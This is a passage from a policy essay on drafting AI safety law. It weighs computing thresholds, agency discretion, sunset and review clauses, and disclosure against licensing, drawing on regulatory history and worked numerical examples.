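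On powers, Broughel prefers information requirements to direct controls, and registration or certification to licensing. He also prefers performance standards, which set a result, to design standards, which set a method. A performance standard for self-driving cars might require a certain accuracy in recognising objects without specifying a particular sensor. Such standards are harder to write for catastrophes, because nobody can measure the rate of an event that has never happened. The standard would have to refer to test results instead, and someone would have to choose the tests.

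The statute can list what the agency may do, such as receive reports, inspect records and fine a company that breaks a stated duty. It should probably not grant a general power to make whatever rules the act's purposes require, since almost any rule might qualify. It is harder to decide whether to let the agency judge the quality of a company's safety document. Officials with that power can find fault whenever it suits them, as in Ball's story, but if the agency lacks it, a company can file a document with no substance. The statute could instead list the tests and results the document must contain, and let the agency reject one that omits them.

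Young suspects that procedural provisions last longer than substantive ones. For an AI law, that means specifying who may change a definition, in which direction, on what evidence and after how much notice. Courts can also enforce procedural clauses more easily, because a judge can tell whether an agency published its evidence before it changed a threshold but may struggle to decide whether a safety plan was reasonable. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court told federal courts to interpret ambiguous statutes themselves instead of deferring to agencies, so judges may now decide what a vague clause means.

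Court review tends to protect companies better than the public. A developer that is fined has a strong reason to sue, but when an agency does nothing, there may be no one with both the standing and the money to challenge it. A drafter can guard against a captured agency neglecting its work by writing duties with deadlines ("shall publish by 1 March" instead of "may publish") and specifying who can sue if the agency misses them.

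### What happens to a computing threshold after two years

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^26 operations because it thinks models trained with that much compute are the first dangerous enough to regulate. Developers improve their methods, so they need fewer operations each year to reach the same ability. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, after t years a developer can match the original model with 10^26 / g^t operations.

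| Years after the law passes | Operations needed if efficiency improves 3x a year | Operations needed if it improves 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^23 |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years a developer can match the model that worried the legislature with a ninth of the threshold, and the law will not apply. That is close to 10^25 operations, the threshold in the EU's AI law. The true rate is uncertain, so the last column assumes a much faster decline of 10x a year, at which the developer needs only 1 percent of the threshold after two years.

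Cheaper computing causes the opposite problem. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing falls by 30 percent a year. The same run will cost $49 million in two years and about $17 million in five. Much smaller companies will then cross the threshold, which is the problem Ball identified with fixed thresholds. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research organisation that favours restraint in AI regulation, warned the White House about "targeting errors", in which a rule is too broad and too narrow at once. A fixed computing threshold may cover a modest company with a large but unremarkable model and miss a cleverer company with a small but dangerous model.

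Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If a given level of ability is dangerous no matter who has it, the threshold should fall as efficiency improves. If the danger comes mainly from new abilities that nobody can yet defend against, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models improve. Stating the purpose in the statute gives the agency, and any court that reviews its decisions, a way to judge whether a change corrects the threshold or just does someone a favour.

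When the statute fixes a number, officials cannot offer to change it in exchange for favors. But the legislature may neglect to update it. Both problems get worse until the legislature acts, and companies that have fallen below the threshold will lobby against a change.

An agency that may raise or lower the number can fix both problems, but under pressure it can also cause either one. Officials who want more work can lower the number, as Ball feared they would under SB 1047, and a company about to exceed it can ask them to raise it.

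Letting the agency only raise the threshold rules out that kind of expansion and protects small firms as computing gets cheaper. The likely error is that the law will cover too little. Suppose the agency doubles the threshold after a year. With efficiency tripling each year, by the end of the second year a developer could match the original dangerous model with an eighteenth of the new threshold, instead of a ninth of the old one. The agency cannot undo the increase, so a company has to persuade it only once. A drafter could at least let the agency reverse its own increases, down to the original threshold.

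A formula would avoid discretion altogether. The statute could divide the threshold by three each year, for example, but any mistake about the rate would compound. If efficiency improves 10x a year, the threshold will be about 11 times too high after two years. If the statute assumes 10x and the actual rate is 3x, the threshold will be about 11 times too low after the same period.

The choice among these designs also depends on how much the law requires of a covered company. If the company only has to file a report, covering a few harmless models does little harm, and giving the agency limited power to lower the threshold seems worth the risk. The statute might let the agency change the threshold by at most a factor of three each year, never below a fixed floor, and only after publishing its measurements. If the company needs permission before release, each model covered by mistake could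 mean a useful product is kept off the market, and the case for a fixed threshold, or one the agency can only raise, is much stronger.

### The case for letting the agency decide

The best argument for agency discretion is that AI changes faster than legislatures can update the law. Few legislators understand training methods, and those who ask for help will often get it from industry. An agency with its own technical staff could measure efficiency each year and adjust the threshold, while a legislature may not return to the subject until something goes wrong.

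An agency with the power to update a rule might not use it. US vehicle safety standards assume a human driver, and one requires a foot control for the brakes. According to ICLE, General Motors asked for exemptions for a self-driving car in January 2018, the road-safety agency spent 15 months reviewing the request before seeking public comment, and the company withdrew it in 2020 without a final decision. ICLE treats this as a case of rules that no longer fit the technology. It also shows the risk of relying on agency discretion, because the agency had written those standards itself and could have changed them.

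A legislature can also plan for change without giving the agency unlimited discretion. The US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices specify in advance which modifications they expect to make and how they will test them. A statute could likewise list the adjustments the agency may make and the evidence each one needs. Any other adjustment would have to go back to the legislature.

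ICLE would rather wait, because waiting keeps open the option of writing a better rule once regulators know more. Its model is a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight. By ICLE's account, the law barred the Federal Aviation Administration from making safety regulations until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Companies still had to tell passengers about the risks in writing and get their consent. The law is a good example of limiting an agency's discretion by date and by event. It is a weaker precedent for catastrophic AI risk, because space tourists agree to the danger and the victims of an engineered pathogen would not, and because waiting for a serious incident makes sense only if the first one is survivable. The aviation agency also kept its power to license launches and enforce safety standards for the general public.

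Relying less on a computing threshold would remove some of the pressure to give the agency discretion. A law could instead cover any model whose training costs more than $100 million, which would exempt small companies however cheap computing becomes. But a cost threshold would start to miss dangerous models even sooner than a computing threshold. If efficiency improves 3x a year and computing prices fall by 30 percent a year, then after two years $100 million buys what would have cost about $1.8 billion when the law passed. Companies could also dispute what counts as training cost, including failed runs, salaries and discounted computing from an investor.

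A threshold based on the firm, such as its annual research spending or revenue, would cover all of a large developer's models, including small ones and those it uses only internally. The developer couldn't avoid the rules by splitting up a training run. It might try to divide the company instead, so the statute should count affiliates as one firm. Revenue is a weaker measure than research spending because a well-funded start-up may train advanced models before it sells anything.

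A drafter could combine a low computing threshold with a test of firm size that the agency cannot change. The agency could then lower the computing threshold as efficiency improves without covering universities or small companies. Lobbyists would turn to the financial threshold for firm size, but auditors can check it against company accounts, and the statute can adjust it for inflation. The main weakness is that a small company may develop dangerously capable AI at low cost, and if efficiency improves 10x a year, that could happen within a year or two.

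## Choosing an expiry date or a review clause

A limit in a statute stays sensible only if the legislature revisits it, and legislatures are often slow to do so. An expiry date shifts the burden of finding votes from the law's opponents, who would otherwise have to repeal it, to its supporters, who must renew it before it lapses.

Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, points out that the only formal difference between temporary and permanent laws is what happens if the legislature does nothing, since it can always extend a temporary law or repeal a permanent one. In practice the difference is large, because passing any bill is hard. A bill in the US Congress normally needs the approval of a committee, both houses and the president, and whoever controls one of these can often stop it. The same obstacles that make a permanent law hard to repeal also make a temporary law hard to extend.

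### What can expire, and what happens if nobody acts

A drafter can attach an expiry date to a whole law or to a small part of one, with very different results.

| What expires | Example | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| A whole law | The Sedition Act of 1798, which Congress wrote to end in March 1801 | Every duty and power in it ends |
| An agency | The Federal Energy Administration, which Congress created in 1974 with an end date in June 1976 | Duties on companies may survive with nobody to enforce them |
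| A delegated power | About half the powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, due to end in 2005 | The government loses those powers but keeps the rest |
| A single order | A US national emergency, which ends after a year unless the president continues it | The order ends, but the power to issue another remains |
| Nothing (a review clause) | The US communications regulator's duty to review its telecommunications rules every two years | The rules stay in force |

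Suppose an AI law requires developers to publish their safety plans and also lets an agency lower the computing threshold. If the whole law expires, developers no longer have to publish their plans. If only the agency's power expires, they still have to publish, and the threshold stays where the agency last set it. Utah put an expiry date on its AI law, while the European Union relied on review clauses.

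The drafter also has to decide what replaces the law if it lapses. According to *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, renewal depends on the permanent policy that would then apply and on whether certain key legislators can accept it, rather than on the merits of the temporary policy. If no rule would replace an AI safety law, a company that wants no rule needs only one well-placed ally to hold up the renewal. If a stricter rule would replace it, the same company has a reason to support renewal. When a federal law displaces state AI laws, the federal duties and the displacement should end on the same day. If the duties expire first, neither the federal government nor the states will have a rule in force.

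An expiry date does very little when the person who holds the power can extend it with a signature. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president declares an emergency and can renew it each year by publishing a notice. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 more than 40 times. Congress can end an emergency early, but only by passing a resolution that the president may veto. An AI agency that could renew its own powers would probably keep renewing them too.

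### The case for making AI laws expire

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier makes the case for AI in *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, an essay for the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online digest. One of his examples comes from trucking. US rules require a long-haul driver who stops to put warning triangles near the truck. A driverless truck has nobody to put them out, and regulators have yet to approve warning lights on the truck as a substitute. Some unions want to keep the rule as it is. The rule made sense when officials wrote it and gained its defenders later. An expiry date should help with this kind of problem, because the unions would at least have to win a vote to keep the rule, although they might well win.

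Gersen's theory gives three reasons to expect better laws when legislators have to decide a second time. The first is that legislators who know little when they act will often be wrong, and a second decision lets them use what they have learned since. The benefit is small where the first decision was probably right, because the legislature then repeats the work of lawmaking only to reach the same result. With AI, legislators face a lot of uncertainty that later information could reduce.

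He also thinks that people tend to overestimate a danger they have just noticed, and that politicians can't easily refuse to respond. A temporary law lets them respond without committing the country for decades. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and the expiry date made it debate many of the new powers again in 2005 and 2006. In the law review article *Lasting Legislation*, Kysar (2011) argues for a presumption against expiry dates and replies that people underreact to new risks too, because they dislike giving up what they already have and give too little weight to distant losses. If the public is underreacting to AI, an expiry date may remove a rule that was too weak to begin with.

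Gersen's remaining reason is that companies will be more honest with legislators they must face again. But in his own case study, insurers told Congress after the 2001 attacks that terrorism was uniquely uninsurable, unlike natural disasters, and so needed federal support. In the 1980s, about 300 insurance firms had formed a coalition to seek federal support for natural disasters, a fact nobody emphasised at the hearings. Congress passed a three-year programme in 2002 and renewed it in 2005 with tighter terms. Gersen admits that the insurers' testimony is embarrassing for this part of his theory. Kysar adds that frequent meetings may bring legislators closer to lobbyists rather than make lobbyists more truthful.

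A temporary law can also distort the evidence legislators need to judge it. If a company expects a testing requirement to end in two years, it may hire contractors to meet the minimum instead of building a good testing team. The requirement will then look useless at renewal, even though a permanent one might have worked. Gersen notes that the opposite happens with temporary tax breaks, which look more effective than they are because people rush to use them before they end.

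Kysar's main answer is that a legislature can amend a permanent law when it learns more. Her example is the US ban on travel by foreigners with HIV, which Congress put into statute in 1993 and removed in 2008, after scientists had agreed that such travel posed no health risk. The example only partly supports her case, since the change took 15 years.

### Who gets paid when a law comes up for renewal

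Public-choice theory gives one reason to expect companies to lobby less for a favourable rule if it is temporary. Suppose a rule is worth v a year to a company, and the company values each year at a fraction δ of the year before. A permanent rule is then worth v/(1 − δ), and a rule that ends after n years is worth 1 − δⁿ times as much. With δ = 0.9, a five-year rule is worth 41 percent as much as a permanent one, so the company should be willing to spend much less to get it.

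If the company expects to win each renewal with probability r, the share rises to (1 − δⁿ)/(1 − rδⁿ). At r = 0.8, the same five-year favour is worth 78 percent of a permanent one, before subtracting the cost of lobbying for each renewal. The expiry date therefore discourages lobbying only if companies believe the legislature may let the rule end. Gersen adds that temporary laws should be cheaper to obtain, which may bring in smaller interest groups that could not have afforded a permanent one.

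The more serious objection is that politicians can profit from expiry dates. Fred McChesney's *Money for Nothing* (1997) describes rent extraction, in which politicians threaten to take something away and then accept payment for leaving it alone. With an expiry date, they don't need to make the threat, because the benefit ends unless they renew it. Kysar applies the idea to the "extenders", a group of US tax breaks that Congress renews every year or two. She quotes a lobbyist who liked temporary tax breaks because they guaranteed "someone who will help pay the mortgage". Asked why Congress didn't make the breaks permanent, one member replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans wrote to ask for another extension instead.

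The number of tax provisions with expiry dates grew from fewer than two dozen in the early 1990s to well over a hundred a decade or so later. Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that many of these laws are effectively permanent, and that politicians added the dates to get around budget rules. If so, the tax record shows what happens when nobody intends the law to end, and it is less informative about sunset clauses in laws that legislators do intend to end.

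George Yin, Kysar's main opponent, defends temporary tax laws in *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint* (2009) because Congress has to count their full cost. Yin doubts that expiry dates bring politicians more money, because politicians can also threaten to repeal a permanent law, or pass new permanent laws and collect payment for each. Kysar answers that repeal is a weaker threat because it requires a bill to pass both houses, whereas a law with an expiry date ends if Congress does nothing. She adds that US law caps what a donor can give a politician at one time, so a politician may collect more from several renewals than from one permanent deal.

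Kysar's answer is convincing for benefits, but an AI safety law mostly imposes burdens. A developer will not pay to keep a duty it dislikes, though it may lobby to let the duty lapse. Expiry dates on duties therefore carry less risk of the tax-extender problem and more risk of corrosive capture. Certified companies would value protection from lawsuits, however, and would lobby for it at each renewal. A drafter who includes such protection should avoid one-year or two-year renewals.

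### What expiry dates have done in practice

Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976. Reformers there wanted agencies to justify their existence periodically or close, and within a few years about half the states had passed something similar. But Gersen reports that reviews took agencies and legislative committees a lot of work, while the benefits seemed uncertain or small. He quotes the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway. By the 1990s several states had repealed their sunset laws or replaced them with performance audits, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*.

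Texas has kept its sunset system, under which an agency closes on a set date unless the legislature continues it. A Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mostly of legislators, reviews the agency first. The commission reports that the process has abolished dozens of agencies and saved far more than it cost. But the commission is judging its own usefulness, and many of the abolished agencies passed their work to another agency.

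The most favourable estimate comes from a 2025 study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt, which Quandt summarises for the Archbridge Institute. Using about 60 years of state data, they associate sunset laws with a 27 percent rise in real output per person, or roughly $9,000, within ten years. This is hard to believe, because a change in review procedure would then be among the most effective economic policies ever tried, and states would be unlikely to have abandoned it. Quandt says that the average effect is meaningfully smaller when the comparison excludes poorly matched states, and that some groups of states show negative effects. His account of the timing is more useful. The gains seem to come mostly from the first reviews, which clear a backlog of weak agencies, and after that agencies learn how to survive review. Only four states made individual regulations expire, so there is little evidence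 on the kind of sunset that most resembles an expiring AI rule.

Congress renews some expiring laws and lets others end. It allowed a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons to end in 2004. It let a tax exclusion for employer-provided legal services expire in 1992, but made a job tax credit permanent despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring. Gersen concludes that some renewals get as much scrutiny as a new law and others get almost none. These cases don't provide a reliable estimate of how often good laws survive.

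The recent history of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is probably the closest guide to what could happen to an AI law. The act, which passed with overwhelming support from both parties, protects companies from some legal claims when they share information about cyber threats with the government and each other. Bloomberg Government's *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins* (2025) reports that it expired overnight on 1 October 2025, along with the government's funding, after several attempts to extend it failed. Companies lost their legal protection for telling the government about threats.

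Congress revived the act six weeks later, on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026. The White House wanted a ten-year renewal and some members of Congress resisted, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reported in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025). The act then lapsed again for four days. On 3 February the president signed a spending bill that extended it to 30 September 2026, and *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* notes that the renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry. In September the House approved another extension, to 11 December, according to Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that a federal AI bill drafted in June 2026 would have displaced state laws for three years and extended the act through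 fiscal 2035.

The expiry date did not produce the careful second look that Gersen hopes for. Morris reports in *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal* that committees approved bills to update the act, but neither chamber had voted on them by the time of the February deal, which only changed the expiry date. The lapses did not reflect a judgement that the act was bad either, since the first coincided with a dispute over the whole federal budget. Companies liked this law, and an AI safety duty that they disliked would have fewer supporters if it lapsed. Backdating the renewal of such a duty could not repair much of the damage. Congress can restore a company's legal protection for October after the fact, but it can't retroactively make a company test a model before release.

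### When the gamble pays

A sunset clause removes some bad rules but also loses some good ones. Suppose that 60 of every 100 possible AI rules are good and 40 are bad, and legislators can't tell them apart in advance. If the rules are permanent, the legislature keeps all 60 good ones and 36 (90 percent) of the bad ones. If the rules expire, it renews 48 (80 percent) of the good ones and 20 (50 percent) of the bad ones. The sunset clause therefore removes 16 more bad rules and loses 12 good ones, which is worthwhile if the harm avoided is greater than the benefit lost.

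In this made-up example, the sunset clause removes 16 more bad rules but loses 12 good ones. If L is the harm from losing a good rule and K is the harm from keeping a bad one, the clause is worthwhile only if 12L is less than 16K, so L must be less than 1.33 times K. No study of real renewals supplies better figures, but the calculation shows which quantities matter.

For a rule against catastrophe, L may be far larger than K. Suppose a bad rule wastes money on paperwork, a good one makes an engineered pandemic less likely, and losing the good rule does ten times as much harm as keeping the bad one. The clause then prevents 16 units of harm and causes 120. It would break even only if the legislature renewed more than 97 percent of its good rules, and the example of the cybersecurity act gives no reason to expect that. Tabarrok would reject the assumption about bad rules, because he thinks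 captured regulation could make a catastrophe more likely. If he is right, K is also large and the ratio of L to K may be close to one, in which case an expiry date would look much more reasonable.

Lobbying changes the result too, since companies will work hardest to save the rules that benefit them.

| Case | Good rules renewed | Bad rules renewed | Extra bad rules removed | Good rules lost | Sunset pays if L/K is below |
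|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 80% | 50% | 16 | 12 | 1.33 |
| Lobbyists save bad rules | 80% | 80% | 4 | 12 | 0.33 |
| Lobbyists also block good rules | 60% | 80% | 4 | 24 | 0.17 |
| A fallback protects good rules | 98% | 50% | 16 | 1.2 | 13.3 |

If lobbyists get 90 percent of the bad rules renewed, the sunset clause removes no more of them than ordinary repeal would, and it still removes 12 good ones. So the clause works worst under the heavy industry pressure that made critics want it.

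Repeated renewals are also harder to justify than a single one. Suppose the starting rates hold for three rounds and a permanent system repeals a tenth of its remaining bad rules each round. The expiry clause then removes about 24 more bad rules than the permanent system does, but it also loses about 29 of the 60 good rules, so it is worthwhile only if L is less than 0.83 times K. A legislature might therefore give an AI rule one expiry date and, if it renews the rule, switch to a review clause. The case for switching is weaker for rules that become bad with age, such as a fixed computing threshold.

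The calculation treats a lapsed rule as gone for good, which overstates the loss if the legislature soon restores it. *After the sunset*, a study of temporary laws, also finds that they can influence compliance after they expire. For example, a company that has built a testing team might keep it. But a gap of a few weeks is long enough to release a model, and a competitor's release would give the company a reason to hurry.

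The harm from keeping a provision, relative to the harm from losing it, can vary greatly within one law. An expiry date suits an agency's power to block a release or widen the law's coverage, because that power could do great harm in the wrong hands and the basic duties remain if it lapses. A duty to report dangerous capabilities is better suited to a review clause, since it imposes little burden and losing it could be very harmful.

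### Setting the length, the trigger and the reviewer

Kysar says that a law should ideally expire when it starts to do more harm than good, but that nobody can identify that date in advance. A drafter can estimate how long it will take to learn how well the law is working. Suppose a new agency needs a year to hire staff, companies then file two annual reports, an evaluator spends six months studying them, and the legislature needs a year to act. That process takes four and a half years, so a two-year term would force a vote before the evaluator had started. A ten-year term would let the agency go most of a decade without a test, and Gersen expects interest groups to treat such a law as permanent until it is close to expiring.

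Computing thresholds go out of date quickly, so they need a review every year or so, while a longer term suits the agency's powers. The expiry date should not fall at the end of the fiscal year, when a budget dispute could decide whether the rules are renewed.

A calendar date is the safest trigger because nobody can argue about whether it has arrived. Frazier also recommends "sunrise" clauses, under which a law takes effect only once the regulator shows that it can enforce it. California's privacy agency missed its deadlines for writing rules, and a court delayed enforcement. Frazier thinks the state could have avoided this by delaying the law until the agency had enough technical staff. But a legislature that dislikes the law could then keep it from taking effect by refusing to fund the staff. A sunrise clause for AI safety therefore needs a date by which at least the reporting duties apply.

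If a power expires whenever its evaluation is late, companies can help to end it by withholding data the evaluator needs. The statute could instead extend the power once, for perhaps six months, if a company has failed to supply information it was required to provide.

The reviewer should be neither the agency, which has jobs to protect, nor a body that depends on the companies. Frazier suggests law schools and their AI centres. They have the expertise, but AI companies fund academics too, so reviewers should disclose their funding and take none from companies the law covers. The statute should say what reviewers will measure, for instance how many undisclosed hazards the reports revealed and what compliance cost firms of different sizes. Otherwise each side will choose its criteria after seeing the results. The statute should also fix what they review. When the US Senate considered a general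 sunset bill in 1977, interest groups got tax breaks removed from its scope.

Reviews without an expiry date often change little. Frazier reports that nine federal agencies examined more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few. A later study of hundreds of reviews by 22 agencies up to 2014 found that agencies revised, clarified or eliminated text in 90 percent of them. Frazier takes this as a sign that statutes need review too, though clarifying text can be a minor change and agencies may have picked the rules that most needed work. The difference between the two periods suggests that results depend heavily on who is in office.

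A drafter can make a review harder to ignore without letting the law lapse. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed a bill to do this in 1979, but Congress never passed it. The president would have sent Congress recommendations on groups of agencies on a fixed schedule, and if the committees had not acted within a year, the proposals would have gone to the floor of each house for a vote. An AI law could use the same procedure for its reporting duties, with the independent reviewer making the recommendations. Legislators would have to vote in public on whether to change the duties, and if they failed to agree, the duties would stay in force.

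## Requiring disclosure instead of prior approval

An expiry date limits how long officials can hold a dangerous power. A legislature could also avoid creating that power by requiring companies to disclose information instead of seeking prior approval (often called licensing). Sceptics of regulation tend to prefer disclosure because it gives officials much less power that a company would want to capture, but it may also leave them unable to stop a disaster they can see coming.

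### Why a permission power attracts capture

Suppose two companies each have to wait six months for approval of a new model. The larger one can live on sales of its last model, while the start-up has nothing to sell and fifty salaries to pay. The larger company can benefit from this without bribing anyone, just by asking for thorough testing, which will sound responsible. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a study by the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, notes that Microsoft lobbied for AI licensing and asks whether licensing would bring closer scrutiny or favour incumbents.

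The study finds much to admire in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which drugs companies may market, but also calls it a clear example of how regulatory hurdles hinder competition. By one estimate the study cites, fees from companies that apply for approval fund 65 percent of the FDA's work, and the agency negotiates with the industry over how to spend the money. Scott Gottlieb, who promoted follow-on versions of biologic drugs as FDA commissioner, joined the board of Pfizer, a leading maker of them, within four months of announcing his resignation. Industry funding and industry jobs for former officials are both routes to capture, and they matter more when an agency controls who may sell, though neither example proves that the FDA has been captured.

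Officials have reasons to refuse permission even if nobody lobbies them. In the early 1960s, the FDA would not approve thalidomide, a morning sickness drug that caused severe birth defects in other countries. The refusal improved the agency's reputation and helped justify wider powers. An official who wrongly holds back a useful drug is unlikely to hear from the patients it would have helped, because most never learn it existed.

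A simple calculation shows how this difference in blame affects approvals. Let p be the chance that a model does serious harm, H the size of that harm, and D the benefit the public loses if officials refuse a model that would have been safe. Approval is worthwhile if pH is less than (1 − p)D, or equivalently if p is below D/(H + D). If H is ten times D, the public should accept a risk of up to about 9 percent. But an official who expects a hundred times more blame for a harmful approval than for a needless refusal will accept only about 1 percent. That official will refuse models with risks between these two levels, even though the public would gain from them.

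With catastrophes, officials may instead be too lax. If H is ten thousand times D, the public should accept a risk of only about 0.01 percent, and the same official accepts far too much. Tabarrok points out that officials bear little of the harm from a global disaster, which makes the problem worse. The common complaint that licensing makes regulators too cautious is therefore strongest for ordinary harms, and much weaker for the harms that led people to propose AI licensing.

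### The case for asking permission first

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, made an early and detailed case for licences. They argued that frontier models need unusual rules because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread quickly. In February 2023, Meta offered researchers access to a model called LLaMA. Within a week, people had posted its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on several websites, and no regulator could have got them back.

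A disclosure duty is weakest when a release cannot be reversed. If a company discovers two months after publishing a model's weights that the model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, it can report this promptly and honestly, but the report will change very little. The threat of punishment does not solve this problem, because a company can lose no more than it owns. A firm worth $100 billion that causes $1 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it would take too little care even if it were certain to be sued.

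AI Now Institute reaches a similar view from the history of drug regulation. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to show that their drugs were safe before selling them. This moved the burden of proof to the manufacturer. The FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, because a company that wants to sell has a strong reason to cooperate. Recalls and other later remedies work less well. By contrast, most enforcement against AI companies begins with a news story, a whistleblower or an outside audit, often too late to repair the harm. The companies can also treat the fines as an ordinary expense.

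Requiring prior approval also leads companies to produce new knowledge. Drug companies paid for trials because they could not sell their drugs without them, and doctors learned a great deal from the results about how drugs work. A disclosure rule can make a company publish what it knows, but the company may prefer not to do the research.

Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring a licence to deploy an AI model, similar to drug approval. They thought a licence to develop one might also be necessary, since someone could steal a model before its release and a company can do a lot with a model it never releases. They pointed to experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate even for test flights, and to laboratories, which must register before handling certain dangerous pathogens. They wanted licences only for the riskiest AI work and thought that licensing the models of 2023 might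 be excessive. They also warned that a regulator without enough expertise is easy to capture, and suggested waiting periods before former regulators work for the companies they oversaw.

A public-choice critic would notice that several of the 24 authors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which would probably have held some of the first licences. Those ties are a reason to examine the details of their scheme, but they don't refute the argument about irreversible harm.

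The more practical objection is that nobody knows how to approve a general-purpose model. AI Now Institute does not endorse a new agency. It thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications, such as a tool for reading X-rays, much better than the underlying models, whose uses nobody can list in advance. Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* argues that even with medical devices, some unpredictable behaviour emerges only after deployment. An approval based on inadequate tests still delays rivals and may reassure the public more than it should.

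### Building a disclosure duty step by step

A drafter who chooses disclosure has to decide who receives each kind of information. SB 53, California's 2025 law for frontier developers, requires them to publish some information and report some to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*.

| Information | Who receives it | Reason |
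|---|---|---|
| The company's safety framework, with every change to it | The public | Outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did |
| Tests of a new model for dangerous abilities | The public in summary, the government in full | The details could help someone misuse the model |
| Risks from models the company uses only internally | The government | Nobody outside the company can observe these models |
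| Serious incidents | The government and anyone harmed at once, the public once the weakness is fixed | Early publication could help other attackers |

Companies will need to redact some of what they publish, and they will be tempted to redact whatever embarrasses them. The statute can limit redaction to stated grounds, such as security and trade secrets, and require the company to state the ground and the kind of information removed. The company should also keep the full version for officials to inspect. Anderljung and colleagues add that the government's copy is a target for thieves, so officials should collect only what they need and let few people see it.

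In the United States, a company may claim that a disclosure duty violates its right to free speech. AI Now Institute notes that courts review a law more leniently when it requires a company to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its services. A duty to publish a model's score on a named test should therefore be safer from such a challenge than a duty to explain why anyone should trust the model, though the latter is closer to what Kokotajlo wanted.

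A duty to report incidents needs a trigger and a deadline. If the trigger is injury or death, officials won't hear about the near misses that could have warned them. If the deadline runs from the day the company discovers an incident, a company with poor monitoring has less to report. The statute can instead run the deadline from when the company knew or should have known of the incident, and require it to keep logs that would establish that date. Requiring a short first notice, perhaps within three days, and a full report a few weeks later gives the company time to investigate without keeping victims uninformed.

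Penalties for concealment have to be much larger than what a company loses by reporting honestly. Suppose a company loses R in business and legal trouble if it reports an incident, and faces a penalty of F if it is caught hiding one, which happens with probability q. The company gains by reporting only if qF is greater than R. If one hidden incident in ten is discovered, F must be more than ten times R. The same reasoning applies to false statements in a framework or test report, because few readers can check them.

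Whistleblower protection raises q because employees usually know about an incident long before officials do. SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers. A broader clause would also cover contractors, who do much of the testing, and would bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from talking to the government.

A state attorney general can enforce a disclosure rule by suing over false statements, but only if the office has staff who understand them. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" for this purpose. However, if an agency can reject a report as inadequate and hold up the model until it is satisfied, the disclosure duty becomes a licensing requirement. The safer remedy for a poor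 report is a fine and a published notice of what is missing.

### What disclosure did in other industries

Some of the best evidence that disclosure can change behaviour comes from drinking water. In 1996, Congress required American water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of safety limits. Suppliers with at least 10,000 customers had to mail the report, while smaller ones had easier duties. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that, among suppliers that had to mail reports, the rule cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more severe health violations by 40 to 57 percent. According to their summary of the work, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, a large supplier had been breaking the rules about once every two years,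 so the rule reduced this to about once every three years.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the analysis nationwide. They matched similar suppliers on either side of the size limits and compared their health violations before and after the rule. Violations fell by about 33 percent, and the improvement lasted at least four years. Whether a supplier mailed its report or printed it in a newspaper made little clear difference.

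The reason the reports worked is less clear. Bennear and Olmstead first suspected that suppliers feared angry customers, since suppliers already had to give the data to the state and would learn nothing new by compiling it. But in the national data the effect did not vary with customers' income or politics, and Bennear, Olmstead and their new co-author thought it more likely that suppliers had learned from the exercise and improved their processes. They could not rule out that reported violations fell without a matching fall in actual violations. Earlier research had found suppliers timing or choosing their samples to avoid detecting violations, and auditors had found that states correctly reported only about 76 percent of health violations to the federal government. The Transparency Policy Project adds that a 2011 report by Congress's audit office was less optimistic than the Massachusetts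 study.

The Toxics Release Inventory is more famous, but the evidence for it is weaker. Since 1987, US factories with ten or more employees have had to report how much of each listed chemical they release above a threshold. Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and many people credited disclosure. Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, tested this on oil refineries by linking their reports to census data on each plant. Refineries became cleaner, but much of the change was a by-product of ordinary limits on other air pollutants. Earlier studies had found that share prices fell when the data came out, but they treated companies as independent even though all the data appeared on the same day. After correcting this statistical error, Bui found no significant fall for oil companies.

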